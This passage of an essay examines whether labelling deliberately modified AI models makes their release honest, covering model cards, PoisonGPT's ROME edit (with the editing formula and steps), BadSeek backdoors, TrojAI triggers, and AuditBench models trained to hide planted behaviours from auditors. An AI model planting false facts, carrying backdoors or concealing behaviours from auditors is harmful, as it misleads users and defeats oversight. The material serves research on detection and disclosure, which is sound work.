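# Does labelling a deliberately modified AI model make its release non-deceptive? Warnings, consent and disclosure norms in adversarial AI research

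## Modified models, model cards and the people a warning is meant for

Adversarial AI research studies how people can attack AI systems and how those systems go wrong. Some researchers take a working AI model, train it to give false answers or misbehave in some other chosen way, and publish it so that others can examine it. They include a written notice that the model is for research only, should not be deployed, and gives some false answers. Whether the notice makes the release honest, and whether it protects anybody, depends partly on which file it is in and who opens that file.

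### Weights, repositories and cards

A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model responds to what a person types. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machine, copy it or train it further, and the publisher cannot recall it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that the developers of most "open" models publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. People who download these models therefore lack the material that would show what the training taught.

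People share model weights through repositories, which are public sites for uploading and downloading models. The largest, Hugging Face, says it had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026).

Every model on Hugging Face has a page, and the text on that page is the model card. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the card is a file called README.md, stored in the same folder as the weights. One such folder, auditing-agents' *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep*, holds a deliberately modified model, with a weights file of 3.31 gigabytes and a README of about 5 kilobytes. Only the shared folder links the two files, so software can load the weights without opening the README, and a person who copies the weights to another site can leave the README behind.

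Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They were concerned that people choosing a model could not know how it would fail until it had failed on someone. The card is a document of a page or two that discloses what the model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. It also lists out-of-scope uses, in a section inspired by warning labels on food and toys. A sample entry warns against using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That warning comes from a developer who has built something in good faith and wants to keep people from using it for the wrong job, which is rather different from using the same section to disclose that a model is wrong on purpose.

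"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also intends the cards for programmers, companies, policymakers, and "impacted individuals" who feel a model's effects and may want a remedy. Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* aims to reach the same readers but acknowledges that writing one document for all of them is difficult.

Hugging Face's *Building a model card* recommends model cards but does not require them. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found that 67% of 1.86 million models on the site had one. Chae and colleagues found cards on 498 of the 500 most downloaded models, but only 376 had fields specifically about safety, and these often contained nothing stronger than a statement that the model may generate harmful content.

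The model card is the natural place to label a deliberately modified model. A label here means any notice that somebody has altered the model or that it is for research only. A full label also specifies what changed and which answers are false.

People also make new models from existing ones, and Hugging Face distinguishes four kinds of derivative: a fine-tune (the original after more training), an adapter (a small set of added weights that alters the original's behaviour), a quantized version (compressed to run on cheaper machines) and a merge of two or more models. Laufer and colleagues traced one family from a single IBM model, granite-3.1, through 146 derivatives and five generations. Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model line, has a much larger family, with 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face by August 2026 and roughly 200 more arriving each day, according to the Hugging Face report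 that Constellation Research (2026) quotes. Alibaba puts the number above 300,000, Fortune (2026) reported. Each derivative has its own page, and its own card if its maker writes one. A derivative can inherit a flaw in the original's weights whether or not its card mentions the flaw.

### Why researchers modify models on purpose

Some people release modified models to show that an attack works. For *PoisonGPT*, Mithril Security edited a model to give one false answer and put it on Hugging Face. BadSeek, a coding model from 2025, inserts backdoors (hidden entrances for an attacker) into some of the code it writes. Its maker spent a weekend training it from an open model. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, which describes the work, responds to a common belief that a model is safe enough if anyone can download it and run it offline.

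Other researchers need sabotaged models to test detectors on, and they have to be certain which models are sabotaged. The American intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme of such tests from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme's evaluation teams planted hidden triggers in models that classify images, read text or play games, and later in large language models. A model with such a trigger behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. IARPA released the datasets to outside researchers, and the US standards institute NIST hosted a public leaderboard for detectors. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or repositories and never see the training data.

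*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent collection of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty. The researchers then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

Other researchers want to study the flaw itself. They call their modified models "model organisms", after the animals biologists keep for experiments. The speaker in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compares the work to mouse studies, in which researchers create a disease in the lab in order to understand it. A 2023 post, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, explained that researchers worried about AI systems that deceive the people who train and operate them, but had almost no strong evidence of such systems to study, and that model organisms would provide some. Anthropic, the AI company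 where much of this work began, later rebuilt one of its organisms on an openly available model and published it with the training data, saying that auditing research needed more public examples.

Most of this work does not require fooling the person who downloads the file. In *AuditBench*, an auditing program has to identify the planted behaviour by itself, and a researcher can describe that behaviour in full on the model card while withholding it from the program. The exception is a demonstration that tests whether people notice.

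### From the uploader to the end user

PS4CoT's *deepseek-r1-8b-sdf-false-3k* is a model organism on Hugging Face. Its makers taught it 50 false facts by training it on invented documents, 3,000 for each of five subjects, including pharmacology. A training bug also strips the spaces from everything the model writes, so nobody is likely to put it into a product by accident. But its page is like thousands of others, and someone could more easily make that mistake with a version that lacked the bug.

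The uploader writes the card and knows everything about the modification. It is a good card by the usual standards. It names the five subjects, reports the bug, and warns that the model was deliberately given false beliefs and should not be used as an assistant. It does not list the 50 facts, so it falls somewhat short of a full label.

The next person is the builder, who downloads a model and puts it into an application, such as a study aid for pharmacy students. She will see the warning if she reads the model's page to the end. But in the page's text, ready-made commands for four pieces of software come before the card, and each command fetches the model by name. If she found that name in a colleague's script, she could run the command without visiting the page. The only part of the label she would then see is the model's name, which has "false" in the middle.

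A model's name can serve as a warning, but a poor one. The account auditing-agents holds 154 models with names ending in phrases such as "research_sandbagging" (sandbagging means deliberately underperforming) or "animal_welfare". People in the field will understand the warning, but anyone else could mistake a model called "animal_welfare" for a charity's chatbot.

The builder may also never visit the repository, because companies host other people's models and rent out access to them. Featherless AI's page for BadSeek, *badseek-v2*, has the host's own summary in place of the maker's card. The summary keeps the warning, describing the model as backdoored and as a demonstration tool, but a builder who rents the model there depends on the host to include it.

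Without a card, the builder probably couldn't find the flaw by testing. Sheshadri and colleagues set an AI agent to investigate their 56 models. They told the agent that each model had something hidden in it and allowed it ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. These models had been trained not to confess, which makes them harder to investigate than most, and a few behaviours, such as flattery, showed up readily in normal chat. Still, a builder who suspects nothing and tries a dozen questions is in a much weaker position than that agent. The false facts in the PS4CoT model would be even harder to spot, since it picked the planted answer to multiple-choice questions 38.0% of the time, compared with 28.7% for the unmodified model. There is also no dependable way to clean a suspect model, and Reese and colleagues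 call complete removal of a planted trigger an unsolved problem.

The end user, here a student, is last in line. The study aid's chat window shows its name and logo but need not show which model produces the answers, and without the model's name she cannot look up the card, even if she knows that cards exist. Her future patients are even further from the warning, though they are the "impacted individuals" whom Mitchell and colleagues counted among a card's readers. The warning can therefore reach the student only if the builder passes it on, and a builder who had understood it would presumably have chosen another model.

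### Three acts called disclosure

Researchers who publish such models often say they have disclosed what they did. Disclosure can mean informing different audiences, and informing one does not fulfil the duty to inform the others.

When Mitchell and colleagues write that a model card discloses something, they mean that it informs anyone considering using the model. A label is disclosure in this sense. It doesn't make the model any less dangerous, but it warns people who might download it, so they can decide not to use it.

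In computer security, "disclosure" more often means a report to the developer, who can repair a flaw, or to the platform, which can take a page down. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports privately and publishes after an agreed time. Such a report can protect people who would never have read a warning, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Researchers also disclose their methods by publishing enough detail for others to repeat the work. BadSeek's maker took the live demonstration offline in March 2025 because of its cost but left the full code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The *AuditBench* release included the training data and the tools for making the models. People who build detectors need this material, but someone could also use it to make a similar model and release it without a label. BadSeek's label does not warn people about other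 models made with the same code.

### Deceiving someone and harming someone

People tend to conflate two complaints about these releases. The first is that the release deceives people, meaning it leads them to believe something false, and the second is that it harms them.

The deception at issue is the researcher's, which is easily confused with the separate question of whether the model lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement by a speaker who believes it to be false, and they note that ordinary usage normally adds an intention to deceive. On their definition, a model trained to call the sky green may not be lying, because it may have come to believe the claim or may have learned to repeat it without any belief about it. They surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed anything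 other than what they said. This matters a good deal for building lie detectors, which was their purpose, but much less for judging a release. A student who learns a wrong dose from a chatbot has a false belief whether or not the model lied, and the remaining question is who is answerable for it.

Whether a release deceives people is a separate question from whether it harms them. Suppose a researcher uploads an unlabelled model that gives the wrong opening year for a bridge in her home town. A visitor to the site asks it about the bridge, believes the answer and never thinks of it again. The release deceived him but did him no significant harm. The next week she uploads a model that writes working ransomware on request, with a model card that says exactly that. A thief reads the card, downloads the model and uses it to lock up a hospital's records. This release caused severe harm without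 deceiving anyone, and its accurate label helped the thief find what he wanted.

The pharmacology model is a difficult case because its card is honest, yet any harm would still come through a false belief. A builder who reads the card knows the model has been modified, but a student who uses it through a chat window does not, and she may one day act on its answers.

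## PoisonGPT: a model edited to give one false answer

The pharmacology model's card states that its makers taught it falsehoods. The page for PoisonGPT, which Mithril Security released in July 2023, also had a warning, but it didn't mention that the company had edited the model to give a false answer.

Daniel Huynh, the company's chief executive, and his colleague Jade Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, a language model with about six billion weights that the research group EleutherAI gives away. Their edit made the model name Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, instead of Neil Armstrong when someone asks who first landed on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", the real group's name without the "h".

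Mithril Security described how such a model could reach a classroom. A school wants a chatbot to teach history and uses a few lines of code to download GPT-J from Hugging Face. If the account name in that code is missing an "h", the school gets the edited version. A student asks who first landed on the moon, and the chatbot names Gagarin. It answers the next question correctly, so neither the student nor the teacher has much reason to suspect it.

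Mithril called the false name an optional part of the attack and admitted that it was easy to defend against. It works only on someone who makes a typing mistake, and Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the correct name. Mithril thought the edit to the model would be much harder to stop.

### How ROME changes one fact

Mithril made the edit with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that came out of research into where language models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave an older model, GPT-2 XL, a thousand factual sentences to complete. One of them places the Space Needle "in downtown" and leaves the model to supply "Seattle".

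A model of this kind splits text into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. The researchers added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. They then restored the model's internal vectors one at a time to see which brought the answer back. The MLPs in the middle layers mattered most when processing the last token of the subject's name, where restoring their output raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention.

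Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that these MLPs work like lookup tables, taking in a vector that identifies the subject and returning a vector that encodes facts about it. Each MLP contains two matrices (grids of weights) with a simple function between them. ROME treats the second matrix as the table, with its input vector as the key and its output vector as the value. To change a fact, ROME makes one key return a new value.

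The user supplies a sentence with a gap, a subject to fill the gap, and a false ending. Mithril used "The {} was" as the sentence, "first man who landed on the moon" as the subject and "Yuri Gagarin" as the ending. The program then works in three steps.

1. It finds the key, written k\*. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts that each end with the subject, records the vector that enters the second matrix at the subject's last token, and takes the average.
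2. It finds the value, written v\*. It searches for the output vector that makes the model most likely to finish the sentence with "Yuri Gagarin". A penalty keeps the model's predictions for what kind of thing the subject is close to what they were before. No weights change during this step.
3. It rewrites the matrix so that k\* produces v\*.

The formula for the third step is:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

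W is the second matrix of the chosen layer before the edit, and W′ is the same matrix afterwards. C summarises the keys that the matrix receives from ordinary text. To get it, the researchers collect keys from a sample of Wikipedia, set them side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and calculate C = KKᵀ. The raised ᵀ means swapping rows and columns, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Λ is a column of numbers:

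Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of this fraction is the difference between the output the editor wants and the output the old matrix gives. The denominator is a number that sets the scale. The scale cancels when k\* goes into the new matrix, so the output is exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small when k has little in common with k\*. The C⁻¹ steers the change away from patterns that are common in ordinary text. Of all the matrices that turn k\* into v\*, this one disturbs the stored values least, as measured by total squared error. The matrix added to W is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank one.

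The whole edit therefore changes one matrix in one layer and involves no retraining. Mithril did it with published code.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-J with 2,000 false facts. After the edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. They also tested similar subjects for which the original answer was still correct. The correct answer was more probable for 83.0% of these in the unedited model and 78.9% in the edited models, so Mithril's statement that the model stays accurate on every other prompt is a little too strong.

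These success rates come from comparing two probabilities, which is an easier test than checking what the model writes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, counted an edit as successful only if the model's reply matched the planted claim. When they used ROME to plant false claims about everyday matters in five models with seven or eight billion weights, 45% to 90% of the edits succeeded, depending on the model.

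ROME also edits a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same fact stated with Seattle first, and that changing both takes two edits. Mithril's edit changed how the model completed "first man who landed on the moon", so a student who asked PoisonGPT about Neil Armstrong might well still have read that he was the first man on the moon.

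Meng and colleagues had already warned in their paper that people could use direct editing to add malicious misinformation to a model, and they advised against relying on language models for facts where mistakes matter.

### Why ordinary tests miss the edit

Mithril considered whether Hugging Face could catch such models by running every upload through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. It tested the original and the edited GPT-J on ToxiGen, which measures how well a model recognises hateful statements about minority groups, and their accuracy differed by 0.1%. Mithril argued that a platform accepting the original on this test would have accepted the edited model too.

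That is true, but ToxiGen contains no questions about the moon. ROME is meant to change only the chosen fact, so the two scores should be nearly equal on an unrelated subject. A single question about the moon landing would have exposed PoisonGPT, but a tester would have to think of that question, and an attacker can choose any fact.

Chen and colleagues ran a better check, because two of their four benchmarks test general knowledge. They planted one false claim at a time in Llama3-8b, a model from Meta, and averaged the results of five such edits. Accuracy fell from 62.40% to 61.12% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 35.81% to 35.24% on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Scores on the two reasoning tests barely changed. The researchers also used ROME to correct a model's mistakes, and the scores changed about as little. A builder who noticed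 a slightly lower score therefore could not tell whether someone had corrected the model or planted a false claim in it.

Some edits do affect a model's other answers. When Chen and colleagues planted a single prejudiced sentence about women, the model also gave more biased answers to questions about race, religion and sexual orientation. A fairness test might detect that, but a wrong name in the history of space travel would have no comparable side effect to reveal it.

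### What the page said, and why it came down

According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), a warning on the model's Hugging Face page said that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research. The warning did not reveal that Mithril had rigged the model to give false information.

People who read the label would have learned that somebody other than EleutherAI had uploaded the file, which corrected the false impression given by the account name. But the label did not mention the false answer. Readers could still have taken the file for an ordinary copy of GPT-J, since people often re-upload popular models, and they could not have learned from "only for research" which answers to distrust. The full explanation was in Mithril's blog post, on a different website.

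People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh told Vice he was "pretty sure" that they knew about the modification and wanted to study it. He doubted that anyone had put the model into a product, or had left out the "h" by accident and used the model without knowing it had been modified. He may be right, since there were few downloads and the blog post sent curious readers to the page. But a download count does not show who the downloaders were or what they had read, and he offered no other evidence.

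Huynh told Vice that the upload was "mostly an educational example with little impact". He said the base model was not very powerful and the edited version was essentially the same as the original, apart from its answer about the moon landing. This reassurance also fits poorly with the blog post, which had said that anyone setting up a language model could now pick up a malicious one that spreads falsehoods "at scale".

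He gave this as the reason Mithril had not told Hugging Face about the upload beforehand, although the two companies had already been in touch several times. Huynh said that, in retrospect, more coordination could have been useful "to properly market our findings", and he promised to work more closely with Hugging Face on future releases.

Marketing was part of the project from the start. The blog post advertised AICert, a tool Mithril was about to launch, and invited readers to join a waiting list. AICert was to issue certificates with cryptographic proof that a model came from particular training data and code. Vice called PoisonGPT a "promotional stunt" as well as a proof of concept. The problem could be real even though Mithril was selling a remedy, but the company stood to gain from making it look alarming. Its claim that there was no way to know where models come from should be read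 with that in mind.

Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, made a similar point. She agreed with Mithril that people need to know where models and their data come from. But she said that Mithril's framing served as an advertisement, and that the company had really shown how little anyone can see of the data behind a model. She thought Hugging Face's procedures already limited how far such a model could spread, but conceded that the best current ways of examining a model can miss critical parts of its behaviour.

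Mithril and Hugging Face explain the removal differently. Mithril wrote in a note added to its blog post that Hugging Face had disabled the repository "because we admitted publicly to this model being malicious". The notice on Hugging Face's *gpt-j-6B* page gives the reason as "breaking the platform ToS [terms of service] and Content Guidelines". Tousignant told Vice that intentionally deceptive content was against the company's policy.

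Both accounts can be partly true, since Hugging Face may have learned of the deception from the blog post. If the admission was the offence, though, an uploader is safer saying nothing than writing a full label. If the offence was instead the deception, an accurately described model under a name that didn't mislead might have stayed up. Mithril Security's *gpt-j-6B* (2023), a copy of the model that Mithril uploaded under its own name, gives the second reading some support because it remained online.

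Someone who returned to the disabled page to check what she had downloaded would have learned that the repository broke the rules, but not that the model gave a false answer about the moon.

### How much damage a false answer does

Huynh called the consequences minor partly because the edit was so narrow. Whether an edit stays narrow depends on what else the model infers from the false fact. A model that had fully incorporated the claim that Gagarin was the first man on the moon would also answer that the first man on the moon was a Soviet citizen.

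Models edited with ROME mostly fail to apply a new fact to questions that depend on it. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-J with ROME, the combination that Mithril used. The edited model recalled 88.3% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions that required combining them in a chain of two to four facts. Prompting it to write out its reasoning raised this to 19.9%. Before the edits, the model had answered 40.5% of the same questions correctly with the old facts. A failure in this test does not mean that the model returned to the true answer, because it may have given a third one.

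He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, got similar results on GPT-J with questions that chain two facts. With the edit in an early layer, the model answered 28.3% of them as the edit required when the changed fact came first in the chain, and 3.9% when it came second. Writing the same false fact into six layers raised the average of the two from 16.1% to 31.6%. But the share of neighbouring facts the model still got right fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and its writing grew repetitive. An attacker who uses this method to spread the falsehood further through the model's answers therefore gets a model that ordinary tests are more likely to catch. Slocum and colleagues (2025) also found that edits of this kind stay shallow.

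Training a model on false text changes more of it than editing one matrix does, and Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, measured how far such training affects a model's decisions. They took eight models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Moonshot AI's Kimi, and continued their training on text containing false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 for each chosen country. As a control, they trained the same models on the same text with the true capitals. They then tested the capitals directly by checking which of two cities each model rated as the more likely end of a sentence. The models trained on false statements rated the false capital as more likely in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

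The models then played a game. The board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one, but the model cannot see it. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four named cities, and a rule picks the city that best fits the answers. The rule never changes, so any change in the picks must come from the model's answers. The table gives averages over five runs.

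| Model | False capital rated likelier when asked directly | Rise in picks of the false capital, compared with truthful training | Correct picks after truthful training | Correct picks after false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 14.4 points | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 4.0 points | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 3.1 points | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 4.4 points | 84.7% | 79.2% |
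| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.7 points | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 10.3 points | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 2.4 points | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 3.8 points | 84.2% | 78.9% |

A model that almost always names the wrong capital thus picks it in the game only a little more often than a truthfully trained model does. Part of the gap between naming and picking comes from the game's design, which includes spare questions so that one wrong answer cannot change the pick. The false capital beats the true one only if it is favoured by at least three of the four questions that separate them, or by two with a favourable tie-break. But the effect was already weak before this rule was applied. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model leaned towards the false one 42.4% of the time, against 27% to 29% for truthfully trained versions.

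Counting how often a model picks the false capital also understates the harm. Gemma picked it 10.3 points more often, but its accuracy fell 26.4 points. Some of its answers fitted the true capital and others the false one, and such a mixture can indicate a third city that nobody planted.

A model could also answer correctly when asked directly and still pick the false capital on a board. With half as many false statements, the smallest Qwen model still rated the true capital higher in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its pick switched from the true capital to the false one.

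Tian and Rizoiu also tried to undo the damage by training one model on the true statements. The version whose earlier training had replaced true capitals with false ones came to favour the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but it picked correctly in only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. After the same correction, a version trained truthfully scored 88.4% in the games, and a version trained on both the true and false statements scored 82.7%.

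A second experiment used real misinformation, Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for fire offences of all kinds, and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts wrote about arson arrests in 15 of 36 summaries, briefings and similar texts, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Thirteen of the 15 came from prompts that did not mention arson. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so searching for that number would have missed the other eight.

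None of these percentages carries over directly to PoisonGPT. Tian and Rizoiu trained their models on thousands of false statements about a whole group of countries, while Mithril changed one matrix to alter one fact. The lost accuracy and the failed corrections may well be effects of that heavier training, and there is no reason to expect a ROME edit about the moon to ruin a model's geography. But how reliably a model repeats a planted claim is still a poor guide to what it does with the claim elsewhere, and Zhong and colleagues' results with chained questions suggest the same for GPT-J and ROME.

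The weak effect on later decisions does not reduce the harm when the direct answer causes it. The student in Mithril's classroom example asks who was first on the moon and copies down the answer, so the model does no further reasoning. She gets a wrong answer in a history test, which is minor because Mithril chose a harmless fact. But Chen and colleagues used the same method to try to plant other false claims, including that vaccines contain microchips.

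## When a labelled falsehood still deceives

In Mithril's classroom example, a student believes that Yuri Gagarin was first on the moon, and she has never opened the web page with the notice that could correct her. It is harder to say who deceived her, because Mithril never spoke to her and had put the notice where anyone who looked could find it, while the school that set up the chatbot thought its answers were sound. Working out who is to blame takes some care with the words "lying", "misleading" and "deceiving", which people use almost interchangeably.

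### Lying, misleading and deceiving

Philosophers have never settled on one definition of lying. James Edwin Mahon gives the most widely accepted one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008): to lie is to tell someone something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false, and the listener doesn't have to believe it. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade turns out to be there. By this definition the prisoner lied, although what he said was true.

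Deceiving, by contrast, requires that the other person end up with a false belief. On what Mahon calls the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause her to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. If she doesn't come to believe it, he has only tried to deceive her. He doesn't need to lie to her, or even to say anything. In Kant's example, he packs a bag as though he were going on holiday, in order to catch a thief. He can also deceive people he isn't addressing. Two people who know that the FBI is listening to their phone call can deceive the agents by what they say to each other.

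Someone can also deceive by telling the truth but leaving something out. In an example Mahon repeats, John asks his partner Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call a true statement of this kind a palter. Jennifer Saul's example is Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", which was true in the present tense but suggested that there had never been one.

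Philosophers disagree about whether deceiving must be deliberate. Saul, Thomas Carson and many others hold that it must, and Carson uses "mislead" for causing a false belief, intentionally or not. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan took a wider view in an influential 1977 article. On their account, one person deceives another by causing or allowing her to gain a false belief, keep a false belief, lose a true belief or remain without a true belief. That makes eight kinds of deception, none of which has to be intentional. Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, put the difference between causing and allowing into formal logic. They treat deception as reasoning about causes and find that this reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that one more fact can overturn the conclusion. With a modified model, whether the reader saw the label can be such a fact.

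Mahon doubts that keeping someone from a true belief is deception at all. A person who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, but not mistaken like someone who thinks it is Riga. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes a middle position, which fits modified models well, that deliberately withholding information is deception when it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion. A builder who downloads a modified model without a label concludes that it is an ordinary model, because nearly all models are, and her users then believe its output.

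Carson's usage also suits these cases better than Chisholm and Feehan's. Every language model gives some false answers, so on the widest definition everyone who has uploaded one is a deceiver. If deception must be deliberate, it matters whether someone intended a result or only foresaw it. A researcher who publishes a model organism hardly ever wants a student to believe the planted falsehood. Usually the worst one can say is that he could have foreseen that she would believe it. In that case he has misled her without deceiving her, though he may still be responsible for the harm.

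It is hard to call the model itself a liar, because Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence that model organisms disbelieve the false answers they give. Mahon notes that people can lie to each other through machines, for example by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine. In such cases, the person using the machine is the liar. A model can deceive if deceiving only means causing a false belief, but in that sense it is no more responsible than a lamp that makes a white object look red.

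### What a label has to do

A release deceives a particular person only if she ends up believing something false because of it. A label prevents this by giving her a reason to reject the falsehood at the moment when she would otherwise have accepted it. It can do so only if:

1. it states what is false;
2. it reaches her before she relies on the model;
3. she understands it.

Neither "for research only" nor "may give false answers", which is true of every language model, meets the first condition. But the reader doesn't always need a complete list of the falsehoods. If a model card says that the model's drug doses are false, a sensible reader won't trust it on any dose, so she doesn't need to know which ones its maker changed. Someone who wants to use the rest of the model does need the list, because otherwise she can't tell which parts are false.

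The label also has to correct every false impression the release gives. A notice saying who really made the model corrects a misleading account name, but it leaves a planted falsehood about the world as convincing as before.

A warning is more usefully judged by whether it arrives before someone relies on the falsehood than by whether it arrives before they believe it, because a correction cannot undo what they have already done. A student who learns about the false dose after her pharmacy placement has learned it too late. Strictly speaking, she was deceived as soon as she believed the answer, but a false belief that is corrected a minute later and affects nothing is a minor wrong.

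A builder who reads only Portuguese may not understand a model card written in English. Even a reader who understands every word may mistake a real warning for one of the routine cautions about harmful content that many model cards carry, especially after seeing a lot of them.

All three conditions apply to one person at a time. The same card can fully inform the builder and leave the student uninformed, so asking whether a release is deceptive makes little sense without saying whom it might deceive. Even a person who has understood the label may forget it and believe a planted answer a month later. The release has then deceived her on Chisholm and Feehan's widest definition, but not on Carson's, because the researcher did what he could to stop her believing the answer.

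### Four releases

Suppose a researcher trains a model to recommend double the safe dose of paracetamol. He wants to know whether an auditing tool can catch the error, and he uploads the model to a repository so others can try their own tools.

The researcher uploads the modified model under his own name, with a card that gives both the false paracetamol dose and the true one. A builder who reads the card and then asks the model about paracetamol knows that its answer is wrong, so the researcher has deceived nobody. She might still put the model into an app to hurt people, but then she is the deceiver and is responsible for the harm. He supplied the tool, though she could have typed the wrong dose into a web page faster than she could download his model. A different builder might fetch the model by name, never see the card, and assume the model is sound. The release has misled her, but the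 researcher has not deceived her, because he put the warning where people choosing a model would expect to find it. She bears some of the blame for what happens next, and so does he if he knew that people often skip the card.

PoisonGPT combined an imitated name with a partial label, so its effect depended on whether a user read the label. Someone who mistyped the name in her code and never saw the page would have been wrong about both the model's maker and the moon landing. Mithril chose the name because people could mistake it for the real one, so this would have been deliberate deception. The label corrected the first mistake for anyone who read it, but not the second. It was true but left out the most important fact. That would be paltering only if Mithril wanted readers to draw the wrong conclusion, and nothing suggests that it did.

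If Huynh was right that everyone who downloaded the model knew what it was, Mithril deceived no one, because deception requires that someone is actually misled. This is a rather weak defence, since a man who digs a pit across a footpath has done something wrong even if everybody happens to walk around it. Mithril would also have had trouble calling the harm unforeseeable, because its own blog post set out the classroom example.

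A builder may also read a full label and not pass the warning on to her users. Suppose she reads that the paracetamol dose is false but still puts the model into her study aid for pharmacy students, because it is small and cheap to run, and doesn't tell them about the dose. She doesn't want anyone to learn a wrong dose, but she does want students to think the study aid is reliable, and she knows it isn't. She therefore deceives them about its reliability, and their false belief about the dose follows from that. She would be in much the same position if the label had said only that some doses were wrong, without listing them. Mahon discusses a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe and convinces a woman that it is. The bridge is dangerous, and on Carson's definition he has deceived her even though he never believed it was dangerous.

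Most of the responsibility is the builder's, because she persuaded students to trust the model by giving it a name and a logo and offering it as a way to study pharmacology. She might reply that she only passed on somebody else's falsehood. Mahon describes a condition that gives this reply some support, on which a deceiver must produce the misleading evidence himself: Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book to persuade him that vampires exist, but not if he merely gets Ben to read someone else's. But the builder did more than hand over a file, since she added the things that made students trust it. The researcher shares responsibility if he could have foreseen such a builder and could have run the same experiment with a harmless falsehood. His share grows if he hears about the study aid and does nothing.

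Lastly, suppose that someone compresses the weights to run on ordinary laptops and posts them on a new page without the card. If he does this to pass the model off as sound, he deceives every builder who downloads it and also their students, whom the builders mislead in good faith. If his conversion script failed to copy the card, he has misled people through carelessness. Chisholm and Feehan would call deliberate removal itself deception, as when someone hides a page of the newspaper so that another person won't learn of an earthquake. Mahon would say that hiding the page only keeps that person ignorant. The disagreement matters less with a model, because the missing warning soon leads to a false belief about a dose.

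The researcher deceived nobody here either, since his label was complete and someone else removed it. But he may bear more responsibility than he did when a builder ignored his warning, because that builder knew the risk and took it. When a careless copier loses the card, the researcher may be the only person who knew about the false dose and made a choice that exposed students to it. He put the model on a site where people copy and convert models every day.

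### How far the comparison with fiction goes

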